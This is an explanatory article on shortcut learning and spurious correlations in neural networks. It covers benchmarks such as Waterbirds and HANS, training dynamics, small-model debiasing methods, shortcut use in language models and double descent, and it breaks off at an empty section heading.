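# Spurious correlations in small neural networks, and how model size affects generalisation and the memorisation of hard examples

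## Shortcuts, minority groups and what counts as a small model

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link in the training data between the correct answer and some property of the input that does not determine that answer. Neural networks often come to depend on such links. A network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training sets the parameters so that the network's outputs match the labels, which are the correct answers attached to the training examples. Training does not restrict the network to the evidence a person would use.

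The usual example is a classifier that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Most waterbirds appear in front of water, so a network can get most labels right from the background alone. The background is a *spurious feature* because it correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. The bird itself is the *core feature*, which does determine the label. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature, such as labelling any bird in front of water a waterbird. Background and label agree in the *majority groups*, which include gulls at sea and woodpeckers in woodland, and disagree in the *minority groups*, which include gulls against a forest and woodpeckers against a lake.

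The same thing happens in medical imaging, where mistakes matter more than they do in classifying birds. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) cites models for detecting a collapsed lung on chest images. The models relied on chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition, and did poorly on patients who had the condition but no drain yet.

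### How an average hides a failure

Here *g* is a group, meaning one combination of label and spurious feature, and *h*(*x*) is the model's prediction on input *x* with true label *y*. The three quantities that matter are the error on each group, the average error and the worst-group error.

$$\varepsilon_g = \Pr\big(h(x)\neq y \mid g\big), \qquad \varepsilon = \sum_g w_g\,\varepsilon_g, \qquad \varepsilon_{\mathrm{wg}} = \max_g \varepsilon_g$$

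Here $w_g$ is the group's share of the data. The average error can be low even when the maximum is high. Suppose one group makes up 95% of cases and has an error rate of 1%, while the other 5% of cases have an error rate of 40%. The average error is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%, so overall accuracy is still about 97%. A model with 1% error on both groups would score 99%, and few people would guess from that two-point gap that the first model gets 40% of the smaller group wrong. About two thirds of its errors come from that group. If the two groups become equally common after deployment, its average error rises to 20.5%, although the model itself has not changed.

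Ordinary training aims at the average. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the mean loss over all *n* training examples as small as possible, where the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse:

$$\hat{R}_{\mathrm{ERM}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

A group with 1% of the examples supplies 1% of the terms in this sum. *Reweighting* divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training data, $\hat{p}_g = n_g/n$, and the sum then rearranges into one mean loss per group:

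$$\hat{R}_{\mathrm{reweight}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\hat{p}_{g_i}}\,\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) = \sum_g \Big(\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)\Big)$$

All groups now count equally, no matter how few examples they contain. However, someone must know the spurious feature in advance and record which group each training example belongs to. The model does not need this information when it makes predictions.

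### Four test beds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the bird example into a dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) and land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from another. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) lists the resulting counts: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Under reweighting, one waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as one landbird on land. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between backgrounds so that there are enough rare cases to measure, and the researchers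 weight the groups by their training shares when they compute an average.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces. The task is to tell blond hair from darker hair, and the spurious feature is gender. Only 2% of the men in the training set are blond, so predicting "not blond" for every man is nearly always right, whereas predicting "blond" for every woman would be wrong about three quarters of the time. A model that relies on the rule for men misclassifies the few who are blond.

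Each item in the language dataset MultiNLI pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses tended to produce contradictions by adding words such as "never" or "nothing". About 76% of the training pairs with such a word in the hypothesis are contradictions, compared with a third of pairs overall.

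Sagawa and colleagues trained standard networks on these three datasets with ERM, and measured them on new examples:

| Dataset | Spurious feature | Training examples | Smallest training group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 94.8% | 41.1% |
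| MultiNLI | negation word | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The same networks were at least 99.9% accurate on the training examples, even in the worst group. They had fitted the exceptions but still failed on new cases of the same kind.

The CelebA test set contains just 180 blond men, so sampling error alone could move the figure for this group by several points. In Waterbirds, some of the labels are wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) attributes an oddity in its results to three landbird species labelled as waterbirds. They are probably the western meadowlark, the western wood pewee and the eastern towhee, which all appear in the list of "seabirds" that *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) took from the original grouping. All three names contain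 the letters "tern", which suggests that a text search for terns included them by mistake.

The errors affect how much of the gap can be attributed to shortcuts. In *MaskTune*, Asgari, Khani and colleagues (2022) corrected the labels, removed pictures that showed several birds, and measured a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% for ERM, against 60% in the original paper. Because the 80.8% comes from a new training run and the 60% is an older published figure, the cleaning may not account for all of the difference. Still, a good part of the original 40% error seems to come from faults in the dataset. A real gap remains on the cleaned data, where average accuracy was 94.0%. Most researchers still use the uncorrected version, on which the 2025 paper again reports 62.6% for ERM. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) also uses Waterbirds as a test bed.

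HANS, unlike the other three, is meant for diagnosis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MultiNLI answer "it follows" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. This rule often works. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". But "The actor was paid by the judge" contains the same words and does not imply it. HANS covers this word-overlap rule and two narrower versions. One accepts any unbroken stretch of the premise, so that "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". The other accepts any complete clause, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept". For each rule, the researchers generated 10,000 sentence pairs from templates, half fitting the rule and half breaking it.

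All four models that McCoy and colleagues tested did well on MultiNLI. On HANS, they were almost always right where the word-overlap rule gives the correct answer, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% where it misleads, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT, then a leading language model, scored 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object. The training data partly explain this. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MultiNLI training examples that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. Of the 261, 133 have a negation only in the premise, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut and keep the first. These scores are from 2019 and can't be applied to current language models, but the test design is still sound.

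### Capacity, and three meanings of "small"

*Capacity* is how much a model can fit. It depends on the number of parameters, and also on architecture and training. One of the four models in the HANS experiment ignores word order, so no number of extra parameters would let it tell "the doctor paid the actor" from "the actor paid the doctor". When Sagawa and colleagues greatly strengthened the penalty on large parameter values during training, the network that had fitted every Waterbirds training image under ERM got only 35.7% of the worst group's training images right.

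A model has *zero training error* when it labels every training example correctly. It is *over-parameterised* when it is large enough to do this in many different ways. Even networks that now count as fairly small can reach zero training error. *SoK*, a survey of research on memorisation (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023), cites experiments in which such networks fitted large datasets with random labels, where there is no pattern to learn. On Waterbirds, a network can reach zero training error by recognising the birds. It can also do so by using the background, which gives the right answer for 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, and memorising the other 240. Training error alone therefore does not show which solution a network has learned.

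People call a model small for at least three reasons, and evidence about one kind of smallness need not carry over to another.

A model can be *small for its data*, with too few parameters to fit every training example. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained versions of ResNet10, a ten-layer image network, at widths from 1 to 96 on CelebA. With reweighting, the narrowest model still misclassified 12.4% of the training examples in its worst group because it was too small to memorise all the exceptions.

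A model can instead be *small for its time*, with few parameters beside other current models. Pham and colleagues compared image networks from ResNet18 to ResNet152, and trained them until training accuracy was at or near 100%. ResNet18 is the small one in that company, yet it has all the capacity it needs to fit its training set. A language model with a billion parameters may likewise rank as small today. Fine-tuned on MultiNLI, it has nearly 5,000 parameters for every training pair, so it is small only by comparison with its contemporaries. (Measured against the vast body of text used for its pre-training, the same model might well be too small to fit everything. The answer depends on which data one has in mind.)

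Finally, a model can be *compressed* from a larger one. Engineers prune away some of the larger model's weights, store the remaining ones at lower numerical precision, or train a small "student" network on the larger model's outputs. A compressed model may have the same number of parameters as one trained from scratch, but it retains some of what the larger model learned, so the question is what was lost in compression.

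### Two kinds of memorisation

The word "memorisation" covers two phenomena that are easily confused. *Label memorisation* means that a model predicts a training example correctly only because that example was in the training set. For example, a network has memorised the label of a picture of a cormorant in a bamboo forest if it labels the picture correctly when trained with it, but not when trained without it. Usynin and colleagues define this formally by comparing performance on an example with and without that example in the training data. *Verbatim recall* is the near word-for-word reproduction of training text by a language model, or the equivalent for images. It requires the model to store the content of the example as well as its label, and it raises privacy problems that a stored bird label mostly does not. Research on shortcuts and rare cases is mainly about label memorisation.

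Label memorisation is also different from overfitting, in which performance on new data gets worse as training goes on. A model can memorise many examples while its accuracy on new data keeps improving. Larger models memorise more, yet they often generalise better, which is puzzling because one would expect storing exceptions, such as mislabelled birds, to increase error on new data. With ERM, Sagawa and colleagues obtained their lowest average test error on CelebA, 4.6%, from the widest network they trained, which made no training errors. On Waterbirds, too, the lowest average error came from a model well past the size at which training error reaches zero. In some settings, test error rises as models approach that size and then falls again beyond it, a pattern known as double descent.

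This improvement did not extend to the minority groups. Across all model sizes in those ERM experiments, worst-group error stayed above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds.

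## Why training finds easy features first, and how compact models stay with them

At the start of training, a Waterbirds network uses neither the background nor the bird, though either would lower its loss because both correlate with the label. *Gradient descent*, the usual training procedure, repeatedly finds the direction that lowers the loss fastest and moves every parameter a small step that way. In practice, the direction comes from a small random batch of examples, which makes the procedure *stochastic* gradient descent, or SGD. It builds up whichever feature lowers the loss soonest, rather than comparing finished rules and keeping the better one. The order matters because the first feature learned changes how much loss is left for the next one to remove.

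### How the first feature slows the second

A model with just two features is enough to show the effect. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1. The core feature $z_c$ always equals the label, while the spurious feature $z_s$ equals it in all but a share $\lambda$ of the examples, which form the minority groups. The spurious feature reaches the model at strength $a$, much as a background fills more of a photograph than a bird does. The model adds the evidence into a score $f$, and the sign of the score is its prediction:

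$$f = a\,u\,z_s + v\,z_c$$

The parameters $u$ and $v$ start at zero. Under the logistic loss, $\ell = \log(1+e^{-yf})$, a standard choice for two classes, each example pushes them by

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u} = \sigma(-yf)\,a\,y z_s, \qquad -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v} = \sigma(-yf)\,y z_c, \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The product $yf$ is the *margin*, which is positive when the prediction is right and large when the model is confidently right. The factor $\sigma(-yf)$ acts as the example's weight in the next step. It starts at 1/2 for every example and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows.

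In the first steps of training, the spurious part of the score, $a u$, grows $a^2(1-2\lambda)$ times as fast as the core part, $v$. If $a$ is 3 and the minority groups make up 5% of the data, the spurious part grows 8.1 times as fast, even though the core feature is more reliable.

Now suppose the spurious part has reached a size $s$ while $v$ is still close to zero. Majority examples have margin $s$ and minority examples have margin $-s$. The spurious part stops growing where the pushes from the two sides cancel:

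$$(1-\lambda)\,\sigma(-s) = \lambda\,\sigma(s) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s^* = \ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

With a 5% minority, $s^*$ is 2.94, so a majority example has a weight of 0.05 and a minority example has a weight of 0.95. The average push on the core feature is then $2\lambda(1-\lambda) = 0.095$, down from 0.5 at the start, and half of it comes from the 5% of examples that contradict the shortcut. With a 1% minority, the push falls to about 0.02. The core feature keeps growing, but slowly, and if training ends in the meantime, the model relies on the shortcut.

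Nam, Cha and colleagues described the same order of events in deep image networks in *Learning from Failure* (2020). They trained networks on digits whose colour matched the label in nearly all training images. The loss fell first on the matching images and only later on the mismatched ones. The correlation mattered only where the spurious feature was easier to learn than the intended one, and it did little harm when they made colour the task and digit shape the spurious feature.

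### Predictivity and availability

The strength $a$ represents what Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call *availability* in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They distinguish it from *predictivity*, which is how often a feature alone gives the right label, $\rho_i = \Pr(y=\operatorname{sign}(z_i))$. Availability covers whatever makes a network more likely to use a feature than its predictivity would justify. They manipulated availability by amplifying a feature's signal in the input and by nesting, which means passing the feature through layers of a random network that the model has to undo to recover it.

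Hermann and colleagues built synthetic datasets that hide one core and one spurious feature in inputs of 100 numbers each. Because the two features correlate, even a statistically optimal classifier would make some use of the spurious one. They computed how much it would do so, and defined *shortcut bias* as a model's reliance on the spurious feature beyond that amount. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks favoured the more available one. When the spurious feature was amplified enough, networks preferred it even if it was less predictive than the core feature.

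Linear models were relatively free of this bias. The two-feature model above is linear and picks up the amplified feature first, but amplification mainly affects how fast a linear model learns. Given enough steps, the weight on an amplified feature can settle at a smaller value that makes up for the amplification. With a single hidden layer of nonlinear units, the bias remained after training.

Hermann and colleagues also derived when this should happen in a two-layer network of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Let $a_i$ be the amplification of a feature and $\mu_i$ the distance of its class averages from zero, in standard deviations, so that a larger $\mu_i$ means higher predictivity. If feature 1 is the more available, the network leans towards it whenever

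$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2$$

A predictivity of 0.90 corresponds to $\mu = 1.28$ and one of 0.85 to $\mu = 1.04$, so by this formula about 24% more amplification is enough to bias the network towards the less predictive feature. The derivation assumes an extremely wide network and replaces part of the mathematics with a quadratic approximation. It gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size in a real network.

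The effect also appears in images. Hermann's team trained ResNet18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours were the two features. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network relied more on the circle's colour, even when it was less predictive than the square's. On versions of Waterbirds in which the bird had a predictivity of 0.99, the background influenced the network more than it would influence an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, blanking out parts of the background and turning the background grey each improved accuracy on pictures where the bird and background indicated different classes.

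On a fixed dataset, they found that the bias grew with the depth of the network, and the linear model, the simplest in the comparison, had the least bias. Since depth is one way to make a network larger, this result is hard to reconcile with blaming shortcuts on small size. However, the core feature in that experiment was itself linear, so the linear model had all the capacity it needed, whereas reading a sentence takes more computation.

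### A proof in which the core feature is harder

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a core feature that really is harder than the shortcut. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is $y=-x_1x_2$, which is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they match. This is the exclusive-or function, XOR. Neither number tells anything about the label by itself, so a network has to combine them. The third number equals the label except in a share $\lambda$ of cases, and the rest are noise. The network has one hidden layer of $p$ ReLU neurons, each with input weights $w_j$ and an output weight $a_j$:

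$$f(x)=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j\max(0,\,w_j^{\top}x)$$

Training draws fresh examples at every step, so memorisation has no part in the result.

Early in training, a neuron's weight on the third number, $w_{\mathrm{sp}}$, and its weight in the XOR direction, $w_{\mathrm{sig}}$, change at each step roughly as follows, where $\eta$ is the step size, $\theta$ is the small initial size of the weights, and $C$ is a constant.

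$$|\Delta w_{\mathrm{sp}}| \approx \eta\,(|w_{\mathrm{sp}}|+\theta), \qquad \|\Delta w_{\mathrm{sig}}\| \lesssim \eta\,\|w_{\mathrm{sig}}\| + \eta\,\theta\,\frac{(\log d)^C}{\sqrt d}$$

Both quantities can grow in proportion to their current size, but the spurious weight also increases by a steady amount of about $\eta\theta$ at each step. The corresponding increase for XOR is smaller by a factor of roughly $\sqrt d$, ignoring logarithms, because only inputs that leave a neuron near its switching point push it towards XOR. At that point, the first two numbers can decide whether the neuron fires. Inputs of every kind push it towards the third number. The spurious weight therefore grows faster at first, though nothing suppresses XOR yet.

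Suppression comes later, by the same mechanism as in the two-feature model. As margins on the majority group increase, the growth rate of the XOR weight falls exponentially in those margins. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that after about as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR without a spurious feature, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group as $d$ grows.

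The theorem requires the number of neurons to grow faster than $(\log d)^5$ and the minority share to shrink faster than $1/\log d$, so it describes wide networks with a vanishing minority, not small networks. It also does not cover much longer training. In simulations with $d=100$ and ten neurons, LaBonte and Muthukumar found that XOR can catch up with the spurious feature when the minority share is large enough. Several neurons switched to XOR around step 500 while others kept the spurious feature, leaving the network with separate groups of neurons for each.

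For a single idealised neuron they also calculate how long the catching up takes. With $s^*$ as above and an initial XOR weight of size $w_0$, the crossing time, measured as steps multiplied by step size, is

$$\tau^*=\frac{\ln(\sqrt{s^*}/w_0)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,s^*}$$

If $w_0$ is 0.01, this gives 12.6 for a 10% minority and 59 for a 1% minority, so making the minority ten times smaller makes the wait nearly five times longer. The smallest network that computes XOR correctly has four neurons, so the ten used in the simulations always provided more than enough capacity.

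### A 4-million-parameter model beside a 110-million one

Everything described so far could also happen in a large model. *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) gives direct evidence on size. It compares two pre-trained language models that were fine-tuned (trained further) on the same MultiNLI data. TinyBERT has two layers and about 4 million parameters, and BERT-base has 110 million parameters. The table gives their accuracy, averaged over six runs, on ordinary MultiNLI pairs and on the HANS pairs that test the word-overlap rule. The "hard" column covers MultiNLI pairs that a model cannot solve from the hypothesis alone. The last two rows show BERT-base trained by a method described below.

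| Model and training | MultiNLI | HANS, overlap right | HANS, overlap misleads | HANS, mean of the two | MultiNLI hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT, ordinary | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.44% | 50.1% | 46.7% |
| BERT-base, ordinary | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% | 62.4% | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, product of experts | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% | 68.8% | 76.5% |
| BERT-base, both losses | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% | 67.9% | 77.6% |

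TinyBERT predicted "it follows" for nearly every HANS pair, so its 99.8% on the pairs where overlap gives the right answer is not evidence of skill. A test of only those pairs would have ranked it above BERT-base. BERT-base was better, but it still got 73% of the misleading pairs wrong, and its score on them varied across runs with a standard deviation of 6 points. The two HANS columns imply that it predicted "it follows" for about 86% of all pairs.

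Sanh and colleagues sorted by hand 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence. In 46% of them, the model wrongly predicted a contradiction, and nearly all of those (43% of the total) had a negation word in the hypothesis. In 51%, it wrongly predicted that the hypothesis follows from the premise, and most of those (another 43% of the total) had at least five words in common between the two. Two known shortcuts therefore match 86% of these errors. The overlap figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of all training pairs share at least five words, a proportion that may be high among long sentences. The count also covers only shortcuts that people had thought to look for. Sanh and colleagues noticed in passing that words such as "dull" and "boring" often went with a prediction of contradiction.

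They also planted a shortcut of their own. In 20,000 training examples they put a digit in front of the hypothesis, and the digit gave away the label with a probability they could set. In the evaluation data the digit was no help. As the digit became more reliable in training, TinyBERT's accuracy on the evaluation data fell quickly, and it reached 0% when the digit was right 90% of the time. At that setting some 2,000 training examples contradicted the digit, and TinyBERT still followed it. (The paper describes the evaluation digits as random. A uniformly random digit would match the true label a third of the time, so a score of 0% suggests that the evaluation digits were in fact nearly always wrong.)

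### Using the small model's mistakes

If a small model mostly learns shortcuts, its errors show where the shortcuts fail, and nobody has to name the spurious feature or record which group each example belongs to. Sanh and colleagues used TinyBERT in this way to train BERT-base, through a *product of experts*. They first train the small model and freeze it. Then they train the main model while adding the two models' scores for each answer, which amounts to multiplying their probabilities:

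$$e_j = w_j + m_j, \qquad \operatorname{softmax}(e) \propto \operatorname{softmax}(w)\odot\operatorname{softmax}(m)$$

Here $w_j$ and $m_j$ are the small and main models' respective scores for answer $j$, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The training loss applies to the combined score $e$, but only the main model learns from it. After training, the main model makes predictions without the small one.

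With two possible answers, an example whose right answer is the positive one pushes the main model's score $m$ up with a weight of $\sigma(-(m+w))$, where $w$ is the small model's score. When the main model is still undecided ($m=0$), the weight is 0.018 if the small model is confidently right ($w=4$), 0.5 if it is undecided ($w=0$), as in ordinary training, and 0.982 if it is confidently wrong ($w=-4$). An example the small model gets confidently wrong therefore has 55 times the weight of one it gets confidently right. As a result, the main model learns little from majority examples, which the small model already gets right by using the shortcut.

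On misleading HANS pairs, the method raised BERT-base's accuracy from 26.7% to 56.4%. (The paper's text gives the gain as 24 points, but its results table shows 30.) Accuracy fell by 3 points on MultiNLI and by 17 points on the HANS pairs where overlap gives the right answer. The average gain over both kinds of HANS pair is about 6 points, so much of the improvement on misleading pairs came from predicting "it follows" less often on all pairs. Adding the ordinary loss back in, as in the last row of the table, recovered most of the lost accuracy but halved the gain on misleading pairs.

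The method also depends on the small model being weak enough. Sanh and colleagues repeated the experiment with small models of up to 41 million parameters. With the largest of these, the main model reached 97% on misleading HANS pairs, but only 3% on the pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer and 28% on MultiNLI, where guessing gives about 33%. It had learned to predict the opposite of what the shortcut predicts. A 41-million-parameter model gets many examples right by using valid features, and a main model that learns only from its mistakes loses those features as well as the shortcut.

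Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) ran into the same problem in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* when they first tried the two-stage recipe, with small models that had at most half the parameters of the large ones. It always worked poorly, sometimes close to chance, probably, they suggest, because the small models had learned "far more than just the bias" when trained alone. They then trained the small and large models together, on the loss of the combined prediction plus 0.2 times the loss of the small model alone. With the extra term, leaving simple patterns to the small model lowers the total loss.

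To keep the two from learning the same thing, Clark and colleagues relied on a fact about probability. If $x_h$ and $x_l$ are what the large and the small model extract from an input, and the two are independent once the label $y$ is known, then

$$P(y\mid x_h,x_l)\;\propto\;\frac{P(y\mid x_h)\,P(y\mid x_l)}{P(y)}$$

The ensemble had to combine its two parts' best estimates by multiplying the probabilities they gave each class, then rescaling the products to sum to 1. Suppose the two classes are equally common and both parts rely on the same cue, which is right 90% of the time. The calculation counts the cue twice and gives 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or almost 99% confidence, when 90% would be correct. Overconfidence raises the loss, so training tends to remove the cue from one of the parts.

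| Task | Shortcut | Accuracy where the shortcut fails: ordinary / mixed | Accuracy on ordinary test data: ordinary / mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | background colour | 67.8% / 81.2% | 95.5% / 93.9% |
| Questions about images | type of question | 57.7% / 68.4% | 77.0% / 74.0% |
| Sentence pairs (all of HANS) | word overlap | 61.0% / 64.4% | 84.3% / 83.3% |
| Animal photographs | background | 78.4% / 80.0% | 90.7% / 90.1% |

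The large model improved on every task, by between 1.6 and 13.4 points, but lost up to 3 points on ordinary data. Clark and colleagues used data in which the shortcut fails to help choose the factor of 0.2, though they used the same value for every task. Two models of equal capacity gave consistently poor results, often worse than ordinary training, so the separation depends on a difference in size. It also depends on their stated assumption that overly simple patterns tend not to generalise. In the animal photographs, a small branch of the network trained on its own was right about 81% of the time, which is hard to explain by backgrounds alone.

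### Language models that know the numbers

TinyBERT is small by present standards, and its weakness on HANS could come from limited knowledge of language. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a task that let them check a model's knowledge. They asked ten language models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families, questions such as which of two rivers is longer. The questions covered ten attributes, including building heights, city populations and the hotness of peppers. For each pair, they used six wordings and both orders of the names. Separately, they asked each model for the two numbers being compared.

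For all ten models, comparing the numbers a model gave would have been right more often than the model's own choices. The smallest models chose barely better than chance. Larger models chose more accurately, but they did not always give better numbers. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave better numbers than some much larger models but still chose less accurately.

The cues overlap with each other and with the truth, so finding out which ones drove the choices takes some care. Mount Everest, for example, is tall, famous and often mentioned near the word "tallest". Lehmann and colleagues therefore labelled each question by four yes-or-no properties: whether the larger item is also the more popular one, whether it comes first in the question, whether its name is closer than the other name to words like "longest" in a standard word-embedding space, and whether the model's own numbers rank the pair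 correctly. They kept the same number of questions from each of the 16 combinations. In this *balanced-orthogonal subset*, each cue is right exactly half the time regardless of the others, so a model that used popularity alone would score 50%.

For each property $F$ they then computed a *risk ratio*, the accuracy when the property holds divided by the accuracy when it does not:

$$RR_F=\frac{\Pr(\text{correct}\mid F=1)}{\Pr(\text{correct}\mid F=0)}$$

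Order had the largest effect among the cues in every model. For Qwen3-1.7B the ratio was almost 2. At an overall accuracy of 50%, that would mean the model is right about 67% of the time when the larger item is in the favoured position and 33% when it is not. Popularity gave ratios of about 1.1 to 1.25, and closeness to words of size about 1.05 to 1.15. Having the right numbers gave a ratio of around 1.5 in the largest models, but had less effect than order in most of the small and mid-sized ones. Lehmann and colleagues warn against comparing the ratios across models, since each depends on how accurate the model is without the cue, so the pattern within a model is safer evidence than the trend with size. Popularity is a shortcut in the usual sense, because more famous mountains do tend to be taller, but the position of a name in these questions carries no information about the answer.

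Another of their tests avoids the problem of comparing ratios. They fitted a logistic regression, a very simple statistical model, to predict which item a language model would pick. Its only inputs were which item was more popular, which was closer to words about size, and any general leaning towards the first or second position. For the smallest models, the regression predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did. For the larger models, the numbers predicted the choices better, although the regression stayed competitive.

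Large models also used their numerical estimates more selectively. Lehmann's team examined questions where a model's estimates and the surface cues pointed to different answers, and compared those where the model followed its estimates with those where it followed the cues. In the 32-billion-parameter models, the gap between the two estimates was on average about 0.79 standard deviations wider when the model followed its estimates. In the 1-billion-parameter models, the difference was about 0.04. The larger models tended to use their estimates when these were accurate and far apart. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were not selective in this way, and followed the surface cues even when their estimates were right. These comparisons are descriptive and do not show what inside the models produces the difference.

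*Chain-of-thought prompting*, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, helped but did not solve the problem. When Lehmann and colleagues tried it on the three Qwen3 models, accuracy and agreement with the models' own numbers both rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and the gap between model sizes narrowed. Agreement was still not near-perfect, even though the model only has to recall two numbers and compare them. In many of the written-out steps that the researchers read, the model seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to support it. Sometimes it skipped the steps, or ran past the limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) without answering.

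### Preference or inability

TinyBERT's score of 0.44% has two possible explanations. The model may be unable to learn how word order changes the meaning of a sentence, perhaps because more common patterns take up its few neurons. Word overlap would then be the best evidence it can use. Or it may be able to learn this but doesn't, because word overlap already gives the right answer for most of the training pairs. A score far below 50% is consistent with both explanations. Rebalancing the training data can help in the second case but will do little in the first.

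A clean test would be to fine-tune TinyBERT on pairs in which overlap carries no information about the answer. Comparing TinyBERT with BERT-base is no substitute, because both were trained on the same data. Some evidence does suggest that TinyBERT is simply a weaker model. On a fact-checking task that Sanh and colleagues added, it scored 69.4% on ordinary data, while BERT-base scored 85.6%. On a version built so that cues in the wording of the claim are useless, TinyBERT's score fell by 26 points and BERT-base's by 30. TinyBERT was worse on both versions, but by this measure it did not rely on the cues any more than BERT-base did. In some settings, larger models rely on cues more.

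In the XOR simulations, by contrast, the failure comes from the order of learning alone. Four neurons are enough for XOR, the harder rule, and earlier work had proved that networks of this type can learn XOR with SGD. Yet a ten-neuron network fails to learn it when the shortcut is strong.

Lehmann's 7- and 8-billion-parameter models fall in between. Missing knowledge cannot explain their errors on questions where they could recall the right numbers. However, a model that can recall each of two numbers when asked may still be unable to recall and compare both in a single answer. The gains from chain-of-thought prompting suggest that this is part of the difficulty, because writing the numbers down lets the model work in steps. But the gains were modest, and many answers seemed settled before any number appeared, which points to a preference as well.

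The CelebA experiments by Sagawa and colleagues come closest to measuring both explanations in one small network. Their narrowest model misclassified more than half of its worst group on test images under ERM, against 12.4% on training images with reweighting. The two figures are not strictly comparable, and a reweighted model can improve on blond men partly by predicting "blond" more often for everyone. But a network that narrow has little capacity to memorise, so its training and test errors should be close. On that reading, roughly three quarters of its worst-group error under ERM came from the training objective and the rest from the network's limited capacity.

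## Double descent: why test error can fall again as models grow

Widening the narrow CelebA network would remove the part of its error that comes from limited capacity, but according to classical statistics, a larger model can also generalise worse. A model with too few parameters *underfits*, meaning it misses real patterns and makes many errors on both training and new examples. As the model grows, both error rates fall. Beyond some size, it overfits accidental patterns in the training sample, so test error rises while training error keeps falling. A plot of test error against model size is therefore U-shaped, with the best model at the bottom. In a standard 2001 textbook, the statistician Trevor Hastie and his colleagues warned that a model with zero training error will typically generalise poorly.

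In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) cited that warning and showed where it fails. They extended the plot to much larger models and found that test error rose until training error first reached zero, at a model size they call the *interpolation threshold*. Beyond the threshold, test error fell again, typically below the bottom of the U. They named the whole curve *double descent*.

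Their clearest experiment used a two-layer network with a random first layer. Only the output weights were trained, so fitting the network amounted to linear regression on *N* random features. On 10,000 handwritten digits, the threshold came at *N* = 10,000. The model of that size fitted its training digits but failed on new ones. With more features, accuracy improved sharply and overtook that of the best small model. The limit of infinitely many features did better than any finite number.

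When *N* exceeds the number of examples, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. Belkin and colleagues chose the set with the smallest *norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The norm was largest at the threshold and fell along with test error as *N* grew further. To illustrate this, they drew curves through ten points on a plane. A model with 40 random features gave a jagged curve with a norm of about 695 (after an adjustment for the number of features), while one with 4,000 features gave a much smoother curve with a norm of about 159.

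The pattern also appeared when training adjusted every layer. For a network with one hidden layer, 4,000 training digits and ten outputs, the threshold was near 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. Belkin's team suggest that statisticians had overlooked the second fall partly because they usually worked with a small, fixed set of features, or used methods that penalise complicated solutions and so flatten the peak. The peak is also narrow, so a coarse sweep over model sizes can miss it.

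### Deep networks and wrong labels

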